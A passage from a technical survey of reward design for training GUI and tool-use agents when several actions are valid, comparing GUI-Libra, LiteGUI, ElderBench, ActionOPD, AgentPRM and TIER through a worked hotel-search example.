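Here $\bar\delta$ is the starting model's average probability of not taking the recorded action, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is that model's value of $C$, and $\rho$ is the smallest share any state has in the recordings. Both results follow from Pinsker's inequality, under which a small divergence allows only a small shift in the probability of any event. A shift at one step also changes which states come next, so the possible drift grows with $H$.

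The limit on $\eta$ is informative when the starting model already matches most of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a model that takes the recorded action 90% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 0.2. But before reinforcement learning, GUI-Libra's 3B model matched only 44.5% of AndroidControl actions, so $\eta$ could be well over half. The limit on $C$ is much weaker. If all 40,000 steps in the reinforcement learning data were distinct states, $\rho$ would be 1/40,000, and the same $\varepsilon$ over ten steps would let $C$ grow by 80,000.

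The penalty can also protect valid alternatives more directly. For a plain expected reward, without GRPO's normalization, the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\tilde r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

All mismatches have the same reward, so they keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If the starting model has the first-click probabilities in the table, ticking another filter stays four times as likely as closing the browser. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy ticks breakfast 82% of the time, ticks another filter 15% of the time, and closes the browser just under 4% of the time. The penalty preserves any preference the starting model had for sensible unrecorded actions, but doesn't strengthen it.

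GUI-Libra's actual weights are far smaller, 0.005 for the 7B model and 0.001 for the others. At those values, the formula puts nearly all the probability on breakfast. So any benefit probably comes more from slowing the policy's drift during a fairly short run of 300 updates than from where the policy would eventually settle.

### Scaling down the negative advantages

The second remedy is *success-adaptive negative gradient scaling*. It leaves positive advantages alone and multiplies negative ones by

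$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat p,\; 1),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that matched and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are settings. With a positive $\kappa$, the discount is largest when few actions matched. The reasoning is that when the policy already concentrates on the recorded action, the few remaining mismatches are more likely to be real mistakes.

The scaling reduces the penalty on valid alternatives, but it reduces the penalty on mistakes by the same factor. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 for the eight clicks above, the four valid alternatives would go from −0.77 to −0.39, and so would closing the browser. A low match rate can also result from either kind of mismatch. One breakfast click and seven clicks on other filters get the same discount as one breakfast click and seven attempts to close the browser, although the agent that tries to close the browser needs much more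 correction.

A smaller penalty for mismatches also doesn't stop the alternatives from becoming less likely. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of breakfast leaves less for the other actions. For a simple policy with one adjustable score per action and probabilities equal to the shares in the table, removing the negative advantages would weaken the push against the other filters by only three eighths.

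The published settings turn out to be mild. GUI-Libra samples eight actions per group, so it is easy to calculate every value of $\lambda$:

| Matches out of 8 | 3B model | 4B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

Groups with no matches or eight matches have zero advantages, so discounting cannot affect them. The group of eight clicks above has three matches, and none of the four models' settings would discount its penalties. The 3B and 7B settings each discount penalties in only one kind of group, by 4%. The 7B model's $\kappa$ is also negative, so its discount applies only when nearly everything in the group matches, contrary to the stated reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings.

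Data filtering may also help by removing steps with many valid actions. Before training, another model predicted each recorded step ten times, and steps with fewer than three matching predictions were dropped. This was meant to remove uncertain or low-quality examples, but steps with many valid actions also produce few matches. If the model chose at random among six equally good filters to apply, this rule would drop the step 78% of the time, compared with about 5% for two filters. The reinforcement learning data came from the filtered set, so it probably contained fewer ambiguous steps than a typical task does.

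### Other ways to use a one-sided check

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may be wrong too. On three sets of coding problems, they found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were incorrect. Their method therefore only makes failing programs less likely, without rewarding those that pass, and it weights each update by the share of the group that passed.

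Across code, logic and mathematics problems, this raised the average share of problems a 4B model solved at least once in 16 attempts to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary GRPO. The result supports learning mainly from whichever result of a check, pass or fail, is reliable. For demonstrations, this would mean rewarding matches and ignoring mismatches entirely. GUI-Libra keeps part of the negative signal because, as Yang and colleagues note, negative updates help stabilize training and keep the policy from narrowing too early.

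Another option is to measure how often the check rejects correct answers and adjust the training for it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a method that has a small model recheck about 10% of rejections. In one experiment where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, training scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. An agent developer could estimate $\eta$ in a similar way by having a judge review a sample of mismatches. However, these corrections assume that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, and in the hotel search the chance of rejection is high at the first filter and zero at the last.

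How much discounting mismatches can help depends on whether undeserved penalties do lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The models learned more slowly at first, then stopped using the mark and reached about the same final reward as with an accurate checker. An agent penalized for ticking the pool box before the breakfast box could likewise learn to stop. But the arithmetic checker always rejected the same format, while the order in which demonstrators tick the boxes may vary between recordings.

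### Results with and without the KL penalty

Yang and colleagues trained models from the same starting point with and without the penalty. The training reward rose along nearly the same curve in both cases. Without the penalty, though, performance on AndroidControl and success on live AndroidWorld tasks got worse as training went on. The policy also spread its probability over fewer outputs. These are the results for the 3B model:

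| Training | AndroidControl match, one try | AndroidControl match, any of four tries | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.5% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| KL weight 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| KL weight 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| KL weight 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

Matching without a penalty accounts for 8.7 of the 12.2 points gained on AndroidWorld. The penalty added the other 3.5 points, or four more tasks out of the 115 that could be run, but a penalty weight ten times larger gave no gain over having no penalty. In a separate comparison, using models trained with a simpler form of fine-tuning, the penalty also added four tasks (20.9% against 17.4%).

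The scores for four attempts show the penalty's effect more clearly. Reinforcement learning without the penalty improved the model's first attempt but made the model less likely to produce the recorded action at least once in four attempts. With the penalty, the model's attempts stayed varied.

Yang and colleagues also measured how well offline scores predict live success across checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). The correlation was 0.89 for checkpoints trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53. Both differences fit the theory, but the reported p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, a gap as large as the one between 0.63 and 0.89 would arise by chance about one time in nine if the checkpoints were independent. Checkpoints from the same run are not, so the evidence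 is weaker than that.

### Results for the scaling

For the 4B model, adding the scaling raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a gain of four tasks. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites, success rose from 22.2% to 24.4%, averaged over four runs. On recorded steps from AndroidControl, the model's one-try match rate rose from 59.8% to 62.3% when it saw only the overall goal, but fell from 87.7% to 86.4% when it also had instructions for each step.

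Differences of this size are within the noise of the AndroidWorld benchmark. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from failures, ran each of four models four times under identical conditions. The best and worst runs differed by 5.2 percentage points for one model and 4.3 for another, but by less than one point for the other two. Emulator timing and leftover device state can change a result even with fixed seeds. Variation between training runs would add to this.

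*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that reached 100% on AndroidWorld and warns that single-trial scores can mislead. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. The untrained 8B model Qwen3-VL scored 30.4% in Yang and colleagues' tests and averaged 53.9% in *AndroidFlux*'s tests. Yang and colleagues allowed only 20 steps and counted a success only if the agent also declared the task finished.

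Another test on the 3B model compared the adaptive scaling with a constant discount. Multiplying every negative advantage by 0.75 gave 19.1% on AndroidWorld, and multiplying by 0.9 gave 20.0%. The adaptive version is listed at 25.2%, but its scores on all the benchmarks are identical to those of the 3B model in the KL comparison, and Yang and colleagues write that they left the scaling out of comparisons that were not about it. If they left it out of the KL comparison, the 25.2% came from a model with no discount, and the test shows only that a constant discount did worse than none.

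### Two explanations for the KL result

The KL result is the better supported of the two, but it does not show that ambiguous mismatches caused the problem. The penalty limits the policy's movement away from valid alternatives, its drift into unfamiliar states, and ordinary overfitting to the training data. Any of these could explain why live success fell while the training reward rose.

For contrast, Yang and colleagues trained models to click on a named element, a task with one correct target and one step per example. Performance rose and levelled off without the later decline, and scores on two such benchmarks correlated at about 0.98 even without a penalty. This fits their theory, but the clicking task removes both the alternative actions and the drift between states, so it can't separate their effects either.

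A more direct test would be to label the recorded steps that have several valid actions, then check whether the penalty and the scaling help mainly on those steps. This would also give a measured value for $\eta$, which is needed to compute the bound and can't be obtained from the recordings alone.

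## Accepting several reference actions and equivalent wordings

GUI-Libra keeps one recorded action per state and reduces the penalty for departing from it. Other work improves the reference itself. If the reference contained every valid action at a state, the unknown $\eta$ in Yang and colleagues' bound would be zero, and a mismatch would show that the action was wrong. Researchers have moved towards this by listing several actions at each state, merging different routes into one graph, and accepting actions that differ from the reference only in form.

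### Rewarding the best match

LiteGUI trains small agents to operate a desktop from screenshots. At a recorded state, Wu and colleagues replace the single reference action with a set $\mathcal{A}_t^*$ of actions that people have checked. The agent's output $\hat y_t$ earns its best score against any of them:

$$R(\hat y_t) = \max_{a^* \in \mathcal{A}_t^*} \phi(\hat y_t, a^*)$$

The matching score $\phi$ runs from 0 to 1. The action type has a weight of 10, the position 5 and the typed text or key 4, and any part that doesn't apply is left out. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to create a folder in the Ubuntu file manager. Right-clicking the blank area, clicking a toolbar icon and pressing Ctrl+Shift+N are all correct first steps, and each scores 1 if the reference set includes all three.

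If two popular buttons are both in the reference set, taking the best score also makes a distance-based reward lower for a click on the blank space between them than for a click on either button.

The eight first clicks from the hotel search show the effect on training. Suppose the four clicks on unrecorded filters were two on pool and two on free cancellation. If a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, GRPO gives these advantages:

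| First action | Times sampled | Set: breakfast | Set: breakfast, pool | Set: all three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick breakfast | 3 | +1.29 | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| Tick pool | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| Tick free cancellation | 2 | −0.77 | −1.29 | +0.38 |
| Close the browser | 1 | −0.77 | −1.29 | −2.65 |

With all three filters in the set, the only action that training discourages is the real mistake.

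Adding pool to make a set of two accepted filters removes the penalty on pool clicks, but it increases the penalty on free cancellation clicks from −0.77 to −1.29 because more of the group now scores above them. A partly widened set penalizes the valid actions it leaves out more than a single reference would.

### Collecting a set

To find alternatives, Wu and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-VL-32B generate five actions at a recorded state. They removed duplicates and asked annotators which of the remaining actions were correct. Annotating 11,000 states took about 120 hours, or about 39 seconds per state.

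This takes little work, but the annotators see only the actions the model proposes. If the model proposes a particular valid action one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of its five proposals contains it. Even if the model is equally likely to propose each of the three hotel filters, five proposals include all three only 62% of the time.

The resulting sets seem small. On 50 test states with several valid actions, the final agent's eight attempts found an average of 0.66 listed actions per state, or 33% of the list, which implies about two listed actions per state. Wu and colleagues call the set a finite approximation and acknowledge that a correct action outside it may score lower, although training with sets did improve their agents' results on live tasks. AgentNetBench, the offline benchmark released with *OpenCUA*, also includes alternative actions listed by hand.

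### Why order needs a model of the state

Each set of accepted actions belongs to one state, and a valid detour can take the agent to a state that has no set. In the hotel search, suppose the demonstrator ticked breakfast and then pool, but the agent ticks pool first and the trainer accepts this. The agent should now tick breakfast. Comparing its second step with the demonstrator's would instead reward clicking pool again, which would clear the box. The check therefore has to keep track of what the agent has done.

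*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents several valid routes through a task as a graph of phone screens. Older adults in China described the benchmark's 249 tasks in their own words. For 119 of these tasks, annotators used real phones to record several valid routes, including each screen, its underlying structure and the action taken. A program then compares features such as visible text and interface components, and merges equivalent screens into one node. The recorded actions become the edges between nodes. An agent passes if its actions follow edges to the final node and it declares the task finished. Clicks can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text only has to match approximately.

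Merging can create valid routes that nobody recorded. Suppose the hotel search also has a parking filter. One annotator ticks breakfast, pool, cancellation and parking, in that order, and another ticks pool, breakfast, parking and cancellation. Both pass through the state with breakfast and pool ticked, so the graph accepts either first half followed by either second half, and the two recordings cover four of the 24 correct orders.

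As the number of filters grows, a smaller share of the possible orders has to be recorded to cover every valid click. Three filters still require recordings of all six orders. With four filters, 12 well-chosen recordings are enough to cover all 24 orders, and with six, 60 are enough to cover all 720.

Zhan and colleagues use their graphs only for evaluation, but a graph could also help in training. If an agent took a different route recorded in the graph, the trainer could show it the screen that followed instead of replacing its action with the expert's, as UI-S1 has to do.

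The program also has to recognize equivalent states correctly. If the page has scrolled past the filters, a screen with two boxes ticked can look the same as a screen with three. Merging them would let an agent skip a filter and still pass. If the program treats screens as different states because of a trivial change, such as a new advertisement, it misses valid routes.

Even a graph that records most valid actions can fail many correct runs. An agent that never makes a mistake, but takes a valid unrecorded action on 10% of steps, would pass only 48% of seven-step tasks. The model Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76% of ElderBench's live tasks and 16% of those scored by graph. Zhan and colleagues suggest that requiring every action to match an edge may explain part of the difference, since an agent in a live app can recover or take another path. However, the two groups of tasks came from different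 apps, so the difference doesn't measure how many valid routes the graphs are missing.

### Letting independent tool calls change places

Tool calls have explicit inputs and outputs, so a graph of the dependencies between calls can replace the graph of screens. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats both the reference and the agent's attempt as such graphs. It writes each call as a line of text and uses a sentence encoder to turn the lines into vectors, which it compares to measure how similar two calls are. It then finds the best one-to-one pairing among calls to the same tool and drops pairs that are too dissimilar. The pairing ignores when each call happened, so independent calls can match in any order.

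M³-Bench has a separate, stricter score for order. The score is the share of pairs of matched calls that keep the reference order, counting only pairs whose calls come from different steps in both sequences. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a test of causally related calls, but their formula doesn't check whether one call depends on the other. Suppose the reference searches for hotels and fetches a weather forecast in its first step, then opens one hotel's details in its second. An agent that searches, opens the details and then fetches the forecast breaks no dependency, but its order score is 0.5.

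Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, put the actual dependencies into a training reward. If $G$ is the set of reference calls and $E$ the set of dependencies between them, the agent's coverage is

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} m(g)\,o(g), \qquad o(g) = \prod_{(j,g)\in E} \mathbb{1}[\mu(j) < \mu(g)].$$

Here $m(g)$ is 1 if the agent made call $g$ with all the reference's argument names, and $\mu(g)$ is the position of that call. The factor $o(g)$ is 1 only if every call that $g$ depends on came earlier. The agent that fetched the forecast last now gets the full score. If it had opened the hotel's details before searching, it would have scored 2/3. An agent can also search for hotels before checking the calendar without lowering its score, whereas ToolRL's turn-by-turn reward could give this order the lowest score.

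An agent rewarded for covering the reference calls can exploit the reward by making many extra calls in the hope that some will match. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore penalize the agent if it makes more than 1.5 times as many calls as the reference. If the reference has four calls, the agent can make six without a penalty, which leaves room for a slightly longer valid route.

Someone has to build the dependency graph first. Abdelaziz and colleagues had a language model decide, for each pair of tools within a service, whether one tool's output was a required input for the other, whether one had to run first to set up the right state, or whether there was no dependency. Their 20 simulated services have 343 tools, which makes 3,214 such pairs. A library of 50,011 tools has over a billion pairs, so *ParaAgent* first shortlisted those that looked compatible, but still needed 3.37 million model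 judgments.

A mistaken dependency causes the reward to reject a valid order, and a missing one lets an invalid order through. A dependency between two tools also may not apply to every pair of calls to them. For example, opening a hotel's details requires a search only if the user hasn't already supplied the hotel's identifier. *ToolLIFT* (2026) handles this at the level of individual arguments. Each argument either contains a value or points to an earlier call's output, and only the pointers restrict the order.

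All four models that Abdelaziz and colleagues trained improved on three benchmarks. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 10.2 percentage points. It is unclear how much the flexible ordering contributed, because the training also rewarded calls that ran successfully, and in their ablations the penalty for extra calls and a bonus for choosing the right tools mattered most.

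A reward can be flexible about the order of calls and still require each call to match exactly. *OrchDAG* (2025) rewards an agent according to how few edits would turn its graph of calls into the reference graph, so getting some of the dependencies right earns partial credit. It treats two calls as the same only if the tool, parameter names and values all match, so searching for hotels in "Lisboa" and searching in "Lisbon" count as different calls.

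### Comparing decisions instead of words

*Distillation* trains a small student model to behave like a stronger teacher, usually by having it copy the teacher's text. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the student act and queries the teacher for its decision at each state the student reaches. It rewards the student for making the same decision, even if the wording differs. The student therefore gets feedback even after it leaves the teacher's usual route, where a fixed recording would contain nothing to compare its actions with.

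At each state, the teacher gives three responses and the student gives four. A matcher compares every student response with every teacher response. For tool calls, a program checks that the tool is the same and puts the arguments into a standard form, so their order doesn't matter. If the arguments still differ, a language model decides whether the calls are equivalent, using the conversation and the tool's description and code. For messages to the user, the program accepts identical text and the language model compares the rest by intent and facts. "You can't change this ticket" and "changes aren't allowed on this ticket" would match. The matcher ignores the reasoning before an action and counts doubtful cases as mismatches.

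If $c$ of the $K$ teacher responses match, the student's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the action is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if it is valid but } c = 0 \\ 1 + \lambda\,\dfrac{c-1}{K-1} & \text{if } c > 0. \end{cases}$$

"Invalid" here means the action breaks the required format or the tool's rules for arguments, not that it is a bad decision. Yuan and colleagues use $K = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the teacher's responses are [A, A, B], a student response matching A earns 1.25 and one matching B earns 1.

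This keeps the teacher's preference for A but weakens it. Suppose the teacher takes one action 70% of the time and another 30%. With one teacher sample, the expected reward for the first action would be 2.3 times that for the second. With three samples and this formula, it would be about 1.7 times. The student would still maximize its expected reward by always taking the more common action.

The trainer executes the student response with the highest reward, which steers the student towards routes the teacher would take. All four responses contribute to the update unless they earned the same reward. Yuan and colleagues divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch, rather than within each group as GRPO does, so a lone mismatch in a group doesn't automatically get a very large penalty.

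### What ActionOPD achieved

Yuan and colleagues trained two students on 6,697 tool-use tasks in simulated environments. They required no successful demonstrations and gave no reward for completing a task. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks whose tasks they kept out of training.

| Student | Before training | Taught by Qwen3.7-Flash | Taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
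| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

The gains of 3.3 to 6.9 points show that rewarding agreement can make an agent better at unfamiliar tasks. The students remained far behind their teachers, which averaged 65.6 and 71.2. On the standard tasks in AppWorld, where tests check whether the agent achieved the goal, the smaller student improved from 9.5% to at most 14.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84.5%.

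A separate experiment compared ActionOPD with other ways of learning from a teacher. The student was Qwen3-4B, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms. The student attempted each of 100 held-out tasks four times.

| Training | Success per attempt | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.5% |
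| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| Token-by-token distillation on the student's runs | 39.6% | 17.5% |
| ActionOPD | 40.0% | 14.2% |
| ActionOPD, rewarding any valid action | 30.8% | 10.0% |
| ActionOPD without the bonus for extra matches | 36.9% | 14.2% |
| ActionOPD, executing a random response | 37.5% | 12.5% |

ActionOPD had the highest success rate per attempt, but only by 0.4 points, and it was the least consistent of the three main methods. Its practical advantage is that it needs only the teacher's answers. Token-by-token distillation needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token, which companies often don't provide, and it usually requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens the same way.

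In the ablations, replacing agreement with a reward for any valid action lowered the score by 9.2 points, nearly all of the improvement. The other two changes each lowered it by about 3 points. If the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. Each configuration also had only one training run.

These ablations don't include a version with one teacher sample or a version that requires exact text. They support rewarding agreement with a teacher but can't show how much of the benefit came from accepting several decisions or different wordings.

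The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a larger model. In another experiment, both were copies of Qwen3-4B, but only the teacher was given extra information, such as reference actions and the user's private goals. The student's success rate rose from 29.2% to 34.0% without access to that information. A developer with only one demonstration per task could use this method to generate more references, although the teacher may favor the route it was shown.

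### Comparing an agent's steps with a person's

In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) use a language model to make the same kind of comparison on the web. They completed 794 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, and wrote down every step. The model receives descriptions of a human action and an agent action and answers 1 if they express the same intent or 0 if they don't. Its instructions are to ignore differences in capitals and spacing but reject a different date or other important detail. "Search for flights" and "find flights" count as the same.

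They use these judgments to calculate the share of the human's steps that the agent also took. They also measure recovery, where an agent departs from the human route and later performs one of the human's upcoming steps. This allows detours, but an agent that reaches the goal by a different route may never count as having recovered.

An agent that chose one step at a time carried out 82% of the human steps, and one that planned the whole task in advance carried out 58%. In the tasks they completed, the figures were 89% and 63%. The second agent therefore left out more than a third of the human steps in tasks it completed, even though the comparison allowed different wording. Some of those steps may have been unnecessary, and the model may have missed some matches, but agreement with one person's route can still be low in a successful attempt.

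Shahnovsky and Dror cite earlier research to support using language models to judge similarity, but in the main text they don't compare their own judge's decisions with people's, so its error rate on web actions is unknown. Zhou and colleagues chose a fixed text encoder for M³-Bench partly because they consider model judges unreliable at checking arguments. An encoder's scores are consistent but can be inaccurate. For example, it may score two bookings as very similar when only the date differs.

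### Equivalent actions and different decisions

Ticking pool first is also correct, but it is a different decision from ticking breakfast. Even a perfect judge of equivalence would therefore reject it unless the references included ticking pool.

More samples from the teacher help only with the decisions they contain. Suppose the teacher's three responses in the hotel search are breakfast, breakfast and pool. The student tries breakfast, pool, free cancellation and closing the browser, all with correctly formatted calls. The rewards are 1.25, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group's average gives +0.69 for breakfast, +0.44 for pool and −0.56 for each of the others. Free cancellation is correct, but it gets the same penalty as closing the browser.

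If three filters are equally likely, three teacher samples will miss any particular one 30% of the time. With six filters, they will miss it 58% of the time. The trainer would need 29 samples at a given state to have a 95% chance of seeing a correct action that the teacher takes one time in ten. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a few samples may contain hardly any matches when many decisions are plausible, as can happen in long tasks. They suggest taking more samples but haven't tested whether this helps.

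More samples also bring in more of the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher makes the same error in 10% of samples, at least one of three samples will contain it 27% of the time. When one does, a student that copies the error earns a reward of at least 1. Adding samples to the reference therefore reduces false negatives but makes matches less trustworthy. LiteGUI's human checks avoid most of this problem but require manual work.

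Yuan and colleagues deliberately don't let the matcher accept two actions just because they are equally useful or lead to the same outcome. Two tool calls must name the same tool. An agent that finds a colleague's phone number in old email therefore doesn't match a teacher that looks in the contacts list, even if both find the right number. To accept the email search, the matcher would have to judge whether it works, and it wouldn't need the teacher's action to do that.

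## Scoring what an action achieves instead of what it resembles

If a user asks for a colleague's phone number and the agent finds it in old email, the agent has done what the user asked, even if the teacher would have used a different tool. To give it credit, the trainer has to look at the result of the search. Several recent methods do this, and they differ mainly in how much of the result they observe. Some run the task to its end, some check only parts of the result, and one has a model predict the effect of an action without carrying it out.

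### Finishing the task from a given step

The most direct way to test a step is to take it, let the agent finish the task several times, and label the step with the share of attempts that succeed. AgentPRM, a training framework that Choudhury published in February 2025, builds on the same idea. Its value for action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected return,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

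where $r_0$ is the reward for the action itself, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards for the agent's later steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task and $\gamma$ is 1, the value is simply the probability that the agent succeeds after taking the action. No demonstration appears in the formula.

In the hotel search, suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time from any state in which the browser is still open, and the reward arrives when it ticks the third box. These are the values of five possible first actions:

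| First action | Value with $\gamma = 1$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tick breakfast | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Tick pool | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Tick free cancellation | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Wait one second | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Close the browser | 0 | 0 |

All three filters score the same, as they should. Without a discount, waiting also gets that score, because a success rate measures whether the agent can still complete the task, not whether the action helped. The discount makes waiting score slightly worse, but it also lowers the value of any correct route that takes more actions, such as selecting a file and pressing Enter instead of double-clicking it. In a group of seven ticks and one wait, GRPO would magnify the gap of 0.04 into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65.

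A trainer can only estimate these values. With four continuations per action, two equally good filters would get different labels 64% of the time, and GRPO would magnify that noise in the same way.

The value also depends on the agent's own abilities. Suppose that, because of earlier training on recordings, the agent finishes the search 80% of the time after ticking breakfast but only 50% of the time after ticking pool. Both clicks are correct, but breakfast now scores 0.8 and pool 0.5. A label based on outcomes can therefore still favor the demonstrated route, although the gap should shrink if the agent gets better at finishing from the other states.

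AgentPRM doesn't restart the agent from chosen steps. It runs whole tasks many times and groups the runs that passed through the same state and action:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{G}(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of runs $\tau$ in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $t$ is the step at which it did so. A PRM then learns to predict these averages, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that the PRM scores highly more likely.

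The averages mean little unless several runs pass through the same step. If only one run does, the step's label is that run's result, so a correct step in a failed run gets a zero. Choudhury found that far more states came up once than repeatedly, even in a text game where actions are short commands. Repeats would probably be even rarer on a screen, where clicks on the same button can have different coordinates. The PRM can partly compensate by generalizing across similar steps.

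The game was ALFWorld, which sets household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Over three rounds of training, a 3B model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. The average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7, but failed attempts can run to the 30-action limit, so a higher success rate alone would lower that average. The method needs a reliable success check and an environment that can run the same tasks thousands of times.

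### Returning to the middle of a task

To get several continuations from one step, the trainer has to return the software to that step each time. Repeating the earlier actions is slow, and it can lead to a different state if a page loads late or an animation is still running. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save checkpoints of the whole environment instead. On a simulated phone, restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 15.7. On a set of simulated computer applications, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. This method doesn't work on a live shopping site, because the trainer can't restore the company's database.

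Chai and colleagues' method combines rewards for matching an expert with rewards for outcomes. It first trains the agent on single steps from checkpoints in an expert's successful runs, rewarding each action by comparing it with the expert's next action. It then chooses how to train on each task based on how often the agent completes it. Below 25%, single-step matching continues, because nearly all full attempts fail and the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. Between 25% and 75%, the agent starts from a checkpoint near the end of the task, continues to the end, and is rewarded for the result. The starting point moves earlier as the agent improves. Above 75%, the agent attempts whole tasks. Chai and colleagues report better performance than ordinary GRPO on complete attempts, with 56–61% fewer interface steps.

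The matching part has a weakness when there are many correct routes. It concentrates on states where the agent's own choices vary, which it measures by

$$\hat D = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $n_j$ of the $N$ sampled responses chose action $j$. This is the chance that two responses chosen at random disagree. If eight responses at the start of the hotel search split 3–3–2 between the filters, $\hat D$ is 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.45. The method therefore selects this state for training and rewards only the expert's filter. Disagreement can be a sign of uncertainty, but it is also what a state with several correct actions produces.

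Demonstrations can provide starting states for training without being used to judge the agent's actions. In one of Choudhury's experiments, half of the training states came from an expert's runs and half from the agent's own, and the PRM scored actions as before. The agent's success rate peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% when all the states came from its own runs.

### Checking the calls and the answer

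Tool calls make other checks possible, because each tool has a published description of its arguments and returns either a result or an error. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, use these to score a whole sequence of calls without a reference sequence. They call a reward *trajectory-invariant* if it depends only on what a program can verify from the sequence and the tools, and not on similarity to any reference trajectory. Their reward is the sum of four parts:

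- $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read the sequence. If it can't, the other parts are all 0.
- $R_{\text{parse}}$ gives up to 3 points for following the tools' descriptions: one for using only tools that exist, one for parameter names and one for data types. Each wrong parameter name or data type costs 0.25 of the relevant point, and a single invented tool reduces the whole part to 0.
- $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if every call runs without an error, and otherwise 0.
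- $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 5 if the final output matches the expected answer, and otherwise 0.

Kulkarni and colleagues then scale the total to run from 0 to 1. One of their examples is close to the hotel search. A user asks for Japanese restaurants in San Diego rated above 4.2, and the agent can filter by cuisine or by rating first. Both orders get the full reward. If the hotel filters were tools as well, dividing the total by its maximum of 10 would give these scores:

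| Sequence | Format | Parse | Execution | Answer | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then all three filters in any order | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| The same, after an unnecessary weather call | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Pool filter left out | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One argument of the wrong type, which causes an error | 1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| One invented tool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

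The agent that finds the phone number in old email would also get full marks. Failed sequences can score differently from one another, so GRPO can learn even when every sequence in a group ends with the wrong answer, which it can't do with an all-or-nothing outcome reward. The answer makes up half the score because, when it counted for less, models learned to write valid calls that ran without errors but didn't lead to the right answer.

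This is still one score for the whole sequence. If the agent leaves out the pool filter, its correct breakfast filter gets the same 0.50 as the rest of the sequence. The agent also loses no points for an unnecessary call, as long as the call works and the final answer is right.

TIER doesn't need a reference route, but it still needs known correct answers. It also needs tools that the trainer can run cheaply, repeatedly and safely, which is easy for a search but much harder for a payment. Kulkarni and colleagues used 163 tools that always return the same result for the same input. Models trained with the TIER reward handled long chains of calls far better than models trained to match references.

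### Comparing the final state and keeping the reference

Many tasks have no answer to compare, because the user wants something done. The natural check is then whether the database ends up as it should. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine this with a reference sequence of calls:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

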